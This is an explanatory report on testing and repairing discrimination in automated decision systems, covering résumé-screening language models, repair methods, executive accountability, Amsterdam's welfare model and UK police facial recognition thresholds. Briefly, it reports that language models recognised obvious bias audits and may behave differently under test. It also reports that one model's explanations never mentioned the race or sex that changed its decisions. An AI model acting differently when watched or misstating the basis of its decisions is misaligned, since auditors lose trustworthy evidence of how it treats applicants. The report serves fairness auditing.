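Galhotra and colleagues used Themis to test 20 versions of decision software, 12 of which other researchers had designed to avoid discrimination. One decision tree, built to treat men and women equally, gave them favourable results at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart. But changing the recorded sex altered the decision for 11.27% of the generated records, so sex still affected individual decisions.

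Testing random records is an inefficient way to find rare failures. The datasets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) allow between 9.2 million and about 4 quadrillion different records. Newer tools therefore search for records whose predictions are likely to flip. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes several, including Aequitas and ExpGA. Aequitas first looks for a discriminatory record and then refines the search, while ExpGA uses a genetic algorithm to vary promising records.

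These tools often produce people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years' experience. As de Souza Santos and colleagues note, altering a sensitive attribute can itself create an unrealistic case and a false alarm. A program called LIMI generates more natural records using a neural network trained to imitate real data. *FairLay-ML* (2024), which presents another testing tool, drew 100 generated cases at random and judged by hand how natural they were. Any team could copy this check. Using only real applicants would avoid the problem but could miss discrimination against people who have not applied yet.

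The number of failures such a search finds also doesn't measure how often the model would fail on actual applicants. A tool that deliberately steers towards bad cases may find 500 of them in a model that would treat almost every actual applicant consistently. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) makes the related criticism that these methods typically show that discriminatory cases exist without measuring whether a gap between groups is statistically significant. Generated cases are most useful for finding faults to repair, and the team still needs rates from realistic applicants to decide whether to release the model.

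### Finding out who belongs to which group

The flip test uses invented people, but comparing selection rates requires knowing the race, sex or other attribute of real people. *Conscientious Classification* calls it a paradox that not knowing applicants' race lowers a team's risk of unintentional disparate treatment but also makes the team less able to detect and avoid discrimination. Every repair method the paper surveys also requires this information.

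Asking people is the most accurate method. The employer should explain the purpose, make the answer voluntary and keep it away from the people and software making decisions. Some applicants will decline, so the tester should calculate how far the missing answers could change the result, as Gerchick and colleagues did for the New York audits. The law can limit what an organisation may ask. American mortgage lenders must ask for applicants' race and sex, whereas lenders offering most other consumer credit generally may not ask for either.

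American lenders often estimate race from surname and address instead, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. This method starts with the racial breakdown of people with the applicant's surname, then adjusts for where the applicant lives. Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are then (40 × 3):60, or 2:1, a probability of 67%. If the lender labels everyone above 50% as Black, it will be wrong about one in three such applicants.

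Errors of this kind can let a bad model pass. If the true selection rates for two groups are 30% and 21%, their ratio is 0.70. But if only 80% of the labels in each group are right, the measured rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 21% = 28.2% for the first group and 22.8% for the second. The ratio rises to 0.81, just above the four-fifths level. Errors can also make a disparity look larger than it is. If a lender marks down certain neighbourhoods, and the method uses those neighbourhoods to decide who is probably Black, the people it labels Black may fare worse than Black applicants as a whole. The method doesn't help with disability, because names and addresses reveal very little about it.

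European data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity, health, religion and some other traits more tightly than information about sex or age. The AI Act's exception for detecting and correcting bias, as worded in 2024, lets suppliers of high-risk systems use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The supplier has to restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, record why it was necessary, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the storage period ends. The EU has since amended the Act, so a team should check the current wording. Even when the exception applies, a supplier still has to persuade people to disclose their ethnicity or obtain that information lawfully elsewhere.

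### When the classifier is a language model

An employer can now screen résumés without training a model. It gives a general-purpose language model the job and a résumé and asks for a yes or no. The employer usually can't inspect the model's training data, so it has to test the model's decisions. Researchers mostly use a version of the flip test in which they change the name on a résumé to suggest a different race or sex.

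In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates, using real job adverts. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names, and several favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3.01 points. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap. It gave the two candidates different answers in 15% of pairs, though most of these differences cancelled out. Some of the differences may reflect particular names rather than race, which a tester can check by also swapping two names from the same group.

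Small gaps in a simple test are poor evidence that a hiring screen will be fair in use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with short prompts that told models not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as an employer would. With the same instructions against bias, gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2% to 11%.

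The effect was hard to predict. With text about Meta in the prompt, three leading commercial models had racial gaps of 6–9% when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed the gaps, but they came back when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the diversity-related phrases from Meta's text made little difference. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, but none of the model's explanations mentioned race or sex.

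Karvonen and Marks mostly left out detailed job descriptions, so their prompts were still simpler than many real ones, and the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. Later studies generally find less bias, but they confirm that the form of the test matters. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found little or no bias linked to names, including Indian surnames associated with caste. But when a model had to choose between two résumés, their order significantly affected its choice. Numerical scores generally distinguished better from worse qualifications more clearly than pass-or-fail answers did.

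In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. They chose their main test before collecting data and planned 36 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, one or two of these would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, none of the differences was significant. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured, so a tester who always puts the woman's résumé second could mistake a bias about order for a bias about sex. The models also nearly always recognised an obvious audit, so they may behave differently in one. Testers can reduce both problems by randomising the order and using the employer's real prompts.

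A screen that makes little use of the résumé can also pass every name-swap test. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) checks for this with pairs in which one candidate is plainly better. Each pair starts from a résumé that meets a job's requirements, and the second version removes some qualifications or adds preferred ones. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 96% of the time, but many models did worse. When two candidates were equally qualified, models often picked one instead of declining to choose. An employer should test with both name-swap pairs and pairs that have a better candidate, because choosing at random would treat every group equally but be useless for hiring.

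*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) describes four experiments that show other ways to approve the wrong model. The first tests language models that summarise résumés for a manager. The researchers generated 250 résumés for a social work job, gave each one white, Black, Asian and Hispanic names in turn, and had five models summarise them. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, a standard metric that measures overlap with a reference summary. Scores were similar for every group, and Llama-2-7B's were the highest. But when another language model took the manager's role and read Llama-2-7B's summaries, it chose white candidates about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic candidates with identical résumés.

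In one pair of summaries by a different model, John Harris's summary was 1,009 characters long and led to an interview, while Diego Hernandez's was 733 characters long and led to a rejection, even though ROUGE rated the second summary higher. Comparing the summaries' length, tone and mentions of relevant strengths pointed to a less discriminatory model, Gemma-2-2B. The manager was simulated, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real managers. Still, the experiment shows that a team should measure the final selections as well as text quality.

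The other three experiments are about offensive or sexualised output, but each has a parallel in hiring.

- *Who writes the test.* Seven language models each wrote 1,000 provocative questions about women, which the researchers put to four chatbots. Llama3-8B appeared the worst overall, but on the questions written by Mistral-7B it looked the best. A screen may similarly pass or fail depending on which model generated the test résumés.
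- *What came before.* Gemma-2-2B produced more toxic answers about gay people than Gemma-2-9B when the question came alone, and fewer when it followed a conversation about maths or health. A recruiter who discusses candidates with a chatbot may get different decisions from one who submits each résumé separately.
- *Which settings the user changes.* In an image generator, turning up a setting that controls how closely pictures follow known images made pictures of Latina women much more sexualised, while other groups' pictures hardly changed. An employer who changes a screen's settings after the test can no longer rely on the result.

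Companies that buy access to a model still need to test their own use of it, even if its developer has tested it for bias. Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. In its summary, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that both perform similarly to the company's earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity. Anthropic reports the same for Claude Sonnet 5. These comparisons are useful for spotting a sudden deterioration, but they are relative, like the limit on change between releases. An employer can't use them to work out what share of women will pass a screen that uses its own prompt, job description and cut-off.

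### Repairing the model and running every test again

When a test fails, *Conscientious Classification* offers three places to intervene: the data, the training and the decisions.

*Changing the data.* A team can relabel doubtful cases, resample the records or give some of them more weight. A common formula sets each record's weight to

(share of people in the group × share with the outcome) / share with both.

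Suppose the training data contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 300 of the men and 210 of the women have a favourable outcome. Each successful woman gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.255 / 0.105 = 1.21, and each successful man 0.85. Both groups then have the equivalent of 255 successes. Reweighting makes sense if the original gap came from prejudice or poor sampling. If the gap reflected a real difference in what the job requires, the weights would distort the data. Another method alters the features so that they reveal less about group membership while still predicting the outcome.

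*Changing the training.* Learning algorithms normally minimise prediction errors. A team can make the algorithm minimise

error + *λ* × gap between groups

instead, where *λ* sets how much the gap matters. Take one model with 10% errors and a 9-point gap, and another with 11% errors and a 4-point gap. The second wins when *λ* is above 0.2. If the standard already says how much accuracy the team will give up, the team can choose the largest *λ* that stays within that loss.

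The team can change the decisions by adjusting the model's cut-offs, without changing the model itself. The guide highlights a method by Hardt, Price and Srebro that needs only totals of decisions, outcomes and group membership, so an outside party could do the work without seeing how the model uses its features. However, separate cut-offs for different groups may be illegal, and a single new cut-off for everyone may not close the gap.

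The guide suggests practitioners prefer methods that change the data or decisions, which work with ordinary training software. It found the leading methods usually performed within a few percentage points of one another, so it is reasonable to choose between them by ease of use.

Karvonen and Marks tried to correct language models by changing their internal activations. They recorded a model's activations while it processed text about different groups, found the direction in which the averages differed, and moved each new activation to the midpoint along that direction. This cut the gaps to below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%, including when a candidate's college was the only clue to race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two others. An employer can do this only with a model whose internal workings it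 can change, which rules out most commercial services.

After any repair, the team has to run every test again, including those the old model passed, because fixing one kind of discrimination can introduce another. Galhotra and colleagues tested a decision tree designed to prevent discrimination by sex, and found that changing the recorded race altered its decision for 38.4% of generated records. In another system, designed to prevent discrimination by race, changing the recorded sex altered the decision for 34.5%. For four ordinary models trained on the same census data with no attempt at fairness, both figures were below 3%.

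The team should retest on new records where possible and check accuracy again. If the system is already in use, the team should also take legal advice on changes made in response to group results. A repair can be relied on only for the model that was tested. In tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white-sounding names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-sounding ones and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. An employer whose supplier replaces the model therefore needs to test again, even if its own prompt and cut-off stay the same.

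## Executive responsibility and the decision to deploy

An automatic check can't block a release if someone with more authority switches it off, and the data scientist who wrote the check usually can't prevent that. Executives set the launch date, pay for any extra data a repair might need and decide how much legal risk the company will accept. *Conscientious Classification* therefore also holds the executive team responsible for a missing test, and makes internal managers responsible for monitoring any system whose predictions can harm individuals. It does not explain what an executive should do when a test has been run and the classifier has failed.

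### One failed test, from analyst to executive

Suppose the résumé screen that passed 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women is due to launch in a week. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.70, and the agreed standard requires at least 0.90. Three people handle the failed test.

| Person | Receives | Decides | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The test result, a ratio of 0.70 | Whether an error in the code or data explains it, and which repairs to try | The model version, test data, result and every repair attempted |
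| Independent reviewer | The analyst's records, the model and the test data | Whether the failure is real and the search for a repair was thorough enough | A separate calculation, any disagreement and a recommendation |
| Accountable executive | A short summary with the recommendation and the cost of each option | Whether to hold, restrict or abandon the screen, and what to spend on repairs | The decision, the reasons, any conditions and the date they expire |

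The analyst finds no error and retrains the screen. It now passes 255 women, a ratio of 0.85, so she reports a second failure to the reviewer. The reviewer repeats the calculation on the same records, then checks whether the analyst left out any attempts that went badly. He agrees that the screen has failed and estimates that a proper repair will take three weeks.

The executive needs the result in terms she can weigh, but she doesn't need to understand the learning algorithm. The screen would have to pass 270 of every 1,000 women to meet the standard, and it passes 255. If 4,000 women apply over the three weeks, launching on time means about 60 fewer women pass than the company has said it will accept. She can compare that with the cost of paying recruiters to read applications for three more weeks. She could also let recruiters use the scores to decide which résumés to read first, provided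 they still read all of them and somebody tests their final choices.

If an executive launches a classifier that doesn't meet the standard, she is making an exception and should sign it as one. The exception needs an end date, because a temporary launch without one can become permanent. The reviewer also needs a way to take the matter to the board or its audit committee without her permission. Otherwise the person who most wants the launch controls whether anyone above her hears of the problem.

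The reviewer's position matters as much as his skill. American bank regulators have long used the term "effective challenge" for critical review that can change a model. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) ties it to incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch lacks the right incentive, and one whose objections executives routinely ignore lacks influence.

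### What regulators ask of senior managers

Official texts differ in how clearly they make a senior manager responsible. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. In July 2024 New York's Department of Financial Services sent insurers a circular letter about AI in underwriting and pricing. In April 2026 the federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The table compares these with the EU AI Act and the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 order against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain.

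| Text | What it asks of leaders | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. The organisation decides whether each system should go ahead and names people who can switch it off. | Voluntary |
| Federal Reserve guidance | Banks define roles and accountability clearly, but the text gives boards and senior managers no specific duties. | Not enforceable |
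| New York circular | The board oversees the insurer's use of AI and outside consumer data, and senior management runs it day to day. Insurers test for unfair discrimination before use and regularly afterwards. | Guidance on how the department applies existing insurance law |
| EU AI Act, Article 17 | Suppliers of high-risk systems keep a written quality-management system. It covers testing before, during and after development, and sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. | Postponed to December 2027 for hiring and credit |
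| Rite Aid order | The chief executive certifies compliance every year. The company must stop using a biometric surveillance system if it cannot control the risks to consumers. | Binds only Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in 2025 |

The "govern" function in NIST's framework is the most direct statement of executive responsibility, but no company has to follow it. In July 2025 the White House asked NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The EU's duty will be enforceable, but it falls on the supplier, not on an employer that buys a résumé-screening tool.

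The 2026 revision removed most of the earlier text's expectations for bank leaders. In 2011 the Federal Reserve expected board members to ensure that model risk stayed within their tolerance. If a bank lacked the data to validate a model properly, it was supposed to tell senior management about the model's limitations, and senior management was supposed to respond, for example by restricting the model's use. Banks were also expected to review every model at least once a year.

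The new guidance has no annual minimum. Regulators generally expect banks to validate a model before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may start earlier if it takes extra care, for instance by limiting or closely monitoring the model. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a language model that reads loan applications. The Federal Reserve tells banks that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) adds that at the same time the regulators withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

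The 2026 text keeps effective challenge, so reviewers must still be independent and have the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". But a bank could follow this advice fully and never run a discrimination test, because the text defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A wrongly rejected borrower suffers a loss that may never appear in the bank's accounts, so executives have to decide to apply the same discipline to harm suffered by borrowers.

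The Federal Trade Commission's order against Rite Aid shows what a regulator may impose when it believes a company has deployed a system without testing it. Between 2012 and 2020 the chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The commission alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and had failed to monitor its false alarms. Staff followed, searched or publicly accused customers the software had wrongly matched, and false matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. The order also required the company to test any later biometric surveillance system before launch and at least annually, and to put a named employee in charge of the monitoring programme.

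The order required an annual certificate from the chief executive, so she could not have claimed that the matter never reached her. The regulator would also have noticed a missing certificate, which apparently nobody did at Earnest.

### Whether staff can raise a problem

An escalation path works only if someone is willing to use it. Several interview studies suggest that people who find problems in AI systems often lack the time or authority to get them fixed.

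*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Many said the work depended on a few committed individuals, who often had no formal role or reward for doing it. Their organisations tended to act only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Someone who finds a disparity before launch can't point to such pressure, even though the problem is easiest to fix then.

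For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Madaio, Egede and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies about how they planned to compare a system's performance between groups. The participants struggled to choose metrics, identify the groups most at risk and get data about them. Business priorities also shaped which groups they chose, since teams had reasons to put paying customers ahead of marginalised people who were not customers. A data scientist can't correct that alone, because a manager decides which markets and customers matter.

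Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed about two dozen technology workers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). Those responsible for ethics had trouble getting attention in companies organised around product launches, and their results were hard to express in the numbers managers used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. People who raised concerns risked their careers, and the risk was greater for those from marginalised backgrounds.

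Software engineers outside ethics teams report similar limits. In *It's About Power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21. Even engineers with relatively secure and well-paid jobs often lacked the power to resolve their concerns. Some worried about losing their income or their visa. In the more recent interviews at a South American software company, staff similarly said that deadlines left too little time for bias tests.

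These studies are small, and people who volunteer to talk about ethics at work may be unusually frustrated. None of the studies shows what share of failed tests executives ignore. But they found similar obstacles for staff, and executives control most of them. For example, a company can give the reviewer a budget or count a justified delay as good work in an appraisal. It can do much less about an analyst's fear of losing her visa, which is one reason to have a reporting channel outside her line of management.

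### How Amsterdam stopped its welfare model

Amsterdam's leaders acted on a bad result from Smart Check, a model the city began work on in 2021 to help find welfare applications that needed investigation. Earlier systems for detecting welfare fraud had led to false accusations elsewhere, and officials wanted to show that a city could build a fair one. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* later obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants. The Rainforest Journalism Fund has a summary of their investigation.

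According to the Dutch government's algorithm register at overheid.nl, Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about an application to label it "research-worthy" or "not research-worthy". The city had trained it on historical data. An employee checked each label, so the model could not refuse anyone a benefit by itself. Its label could still lead to an investigation of an honest applicant, and a fair model would spread those mistaken investigations evenly.

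According to the technology blog post *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, the first version of the city's welfare classifier singled out migrants and men too often, even though none of its 15 inputs was supposed to be sensitive. The city reweighted the training data and tested the revised version before trying it on real applications.

The pilot ran from April to July 2023. The city had said in the register that it would use the pilot to decide whether the new method was better for the people of Amsterdam. The revised model was still unfair to real applicants, with its errors now falling too heavily on other groups, including women. It was also not effective enough to justify its use on other grounds, so the city abandoned it.

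A repair can fail like this for ordinary reasons. Weights that reduce mistaken flags for men can increase them for women, and the applicants in a pilot may differ from those in the old records.

The city made it possible to stop by running the pilot for a fixed period and stating beforehand that it would make a decision at the end. It also compared the model with the existing way of working, so abandoning the model did not leave the welfare office without a process. After a public records request, the city released its models and data, which allowed outsiders to examine the failure.

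Stopping meant losing the time and money already spent. It also left caseworkers to choose which applications to investigate, and their choices may have been biased as well. The city would need to run the same comparison on those choices to know whether applicants were better off. The standard "better for citizens" also left much more to the judgment of whoever read the results than a numerical limit on the difference between groups would have. With such a limit, officials could have shown exactly how far the model exceeded it.

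### The match threshold in UK police facial recognition

British police chiefs faced a similar choice with a system already in use nationwide, and reportedly reversed their first decision within weeks. Forces use the Police National Database to identify people in CCTV footage, phone videos and other images. The software scores a face's similarity to about 19 million custody photos and shows officers the photos that score above a threshold. Unlike with the live cameras in *Bridges*, a wrong match mostly harms somebody whose old custody photo resembles the face in the footage.

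The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned tests of facial recognition software from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the tests, which used images of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photos, balanced by sex and across three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's photo was in the database and the software should have found it. Another 3,914 searches were for volunteers with no photo in the database, so any result was wrong.

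| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong result, all volunteers | Wrong result, Black women | Wrong result, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced a wrong result about 100 times as often as searches for white women. That ratio is imprecise. The testers ran about ten such searches for each of 82 white women, so the 0.1% rate for that group represents roughly one wrong result. The gap between ethnic groups was still too large to be explained by chance. At 0.70, the ratio between the two groups of women falls to about five, but the difference grows from 10 percentage points to 57. An executive who saw only the ratio might think the lower threshold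 was fairer.

A strict threshold makes the software miss more correct matches. At 0.90 it made no false matches, but it found the right person in only 83.0% of searches for Black men, compared with 90.5% for white men. On these figures, 0.85 looks like a good compromise, since it removes more than nine tenths of the false matches made at 0.80 and loses fewer than two correct matches in every hundred. But the volunteers' photos were mostly clear, and CCTV images often are not. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike.

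The National Physical Laboratory also pointed out that the choice of whom to search for can affect the results more than the software's bias. If police mostly search for men, most of the wrong suspects will be men. But the software's errors still fall very unevenly after allowing for whom the police are looking for. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top wrong match if searches followed the pattern of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of those people, although they account for about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of the arrests.

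### Who knew, and who changed the setting

The policing minister, Sarah Jones, told Parliament that the Home Office received draft findings in March 2024, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy between forces, then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias.

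The council reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that they were getting too few leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. According to council documents that the reporters saw, the change had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

The complaint is reasonable but incomplete. At 25,000 searches a month, the fall means that about 10,500 searches that would have returned something returned nothing, but a lead is useful only if it points to the right person. If the right person had appeared in one in ten of those searches, the higher threshold would have removed 1,050 useful results and 9,450 useless ones. If the right person had appeared in nine in ten, it would have removed 9,450 useful results and 1,050 useless ones. The chiefs could have had officers follow up a sample of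 the lost results to find out which case was closer to the truth. The published accounts of the reversal mention falling numbers of leads but no such check.

Official documents confirm the bias and the dates, but only part of the account of the threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests, published on 4 December 2025, lists a new algorithm, reissued training and updated equality assessments among the responses. Neither the *Summary* nor Jones's January answer mentions the higher threshold or its reversal, so the evidence for the reversal is the council documents that Wilding and Boffey describe.

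The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold the police were using. The *Summary* reports that, at the police's operational setting, the software finds the right person in more than 99% of searches for people whose photos are in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that the police were using a threshold in that range. The differences between groups are large at those thresholds. The Home Office described these differences as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

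Responsibility was spread across several bodies. In an earlier answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), Jones said that the Home Office provided the system and the forces used it, and that the forces had to satisfy themselves that they were meeting their equality duty. That follows *Bridges*, in which the judges held that a force cannot leave this duty to its supplier. However, the chiefs' council appears to have set the threshold for all forces, and an individual force could not have learned much about the bias until it received the results.

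Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, the month of the reported reversal. The data protection regulator, the ICO, found out more than a year later. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator sooner, despite its regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies. In a joint statement from their association, the APCC, the elected police and crime commissioners who oversee local forces wrote of a "concerning in-built bias". The tests had been done properly, and for 20 months the organisations that ran the system decided who else saw the results.

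### What inspectors found in 2026

The Home Office defended the system largely by pointing to human review. Before anyone acted on a match, a trained operator and then an investigating officer had to examine it, and the officer had to look for other evidence. In December 2025 the government asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the software, and Jones later said the inspection would consider whether the bias had affected anyone.

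The inspectorate published its report on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the findings. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew but did not always look for enough supporting evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Some users also searched with pictures that were blurred or contained several faces. The inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

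CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, reports in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that police forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. The share had been 14% with the higher threshold, so forces were almost certainly not using that threshold for most of the year. The rise from the earlier 56% is harder to explain, but the threshold, image quality or counting method may have changed.

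Wilding and Boffey note that by November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. This offers limited reassurance, because nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a wrong match, and CaraComp reports that inspectors found gaps in the records of how forces used the software. Someone who became a suspect because of a false match might not know it, and the force might have no record that would show it.

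By December 2025 the Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm, which it said the police could use at settings without significant differences between groups. It planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. The choice of setting will matter for the new algorithm too, because an algorithm that is fair at one threshold may be unfair at the one that produces the most leads.

In August 2026 the data protection regulator called for clear senior oversight of staff who use facial recognition, after its audits of a sample of police forces found mixed compliance, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. The government promised new legislation and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published a week before the inspectorate's report. The inspectors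 noted that no comprehensive statute governs the technology. The police are subject to the equality duty and data protection law, but no law currently sets a maximum difference in error rates.

### Does an executive's signature change anything?

Sceptics can find support in most of these cases. Earnest's staff apparently ignored a written rule requiring certificates, and some police officers had not understood that they were required to verify every match. An executive can sign a form in a few seconds, and may do so because it is complete, without reading the results. If she has a hundred approvals to give each month, she may be unable to read them all carefully.

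Sign-off can also push blame downwards. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which he had little control. Leaders created this risk when they responded to the facial recognition tests by leaving the system running and reminding operators to check its results carefully. If an operator then misses a false match, the records will show that he had received the training and made the mistake, but they may not show that someone far above him had accepted a threshold that made false matches more common for Black women.

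A record that includes the decision about the threshold makes it harder to blame only the operator. An outsider can use it to establish who knew of the test results, which options they had and what they chose. This works only if the record names one person for each decision. If several people share a decision, as in many American hospitals, each can say that another should have stopped the launch.

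An auditor can also check whether the power to stop a launch is real by comparing the log of test results with the log of releases. Suppose a company tested 40 models last year, and eight failed a discrimination test at first. If the company repaired and retested six of them and abandoned the other two, the tests affected its decisions. But if it released seven of the eight unchanged within a day, each with an executive's signature, executive approval was a formality.

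A company whose models have never failed a test is harder to judge, because its models may be good or its tests may be lenient. The auditor can find out which by submitting a model that she has built to fail. If it reaches the final stage before deployment, the process doesn't work, and she has learned this without harming any applicants. Companies already test their staff in much the same way with fake phishing emails.

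Retest triggers are equally easy to verify. They should include a new model version, a credible complaint and a change of threshold, since the police example shows that changing one setting can take the same software from no false matches to thousands. The log should contain a new test and a new decision for each change. Under such a rule, when forces asked the police chiefs to restore the lower threshold, someone would have had to record the expected error rates for each group alongside the expected number of leads, and sign for both.

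None of these checks can make an executive choose well. An executive who reads the figures, accepts the disparity and signs off has followed the procedure, and a company that keeps its records secret can ignore the result until someone sues. The checks are therefore much stronger when someone outside the company can demand the records. Massachusetts gained that power over Earnest through the settlement, and the inspectorate used its own power to find that the safeguards police leaders relied on were not working reliably. Oversight of American banks has loosened since April, because regulators no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance on models. A bank's board must now decide for itself whether to demand the test results and insist on a named person who can stop a launch.
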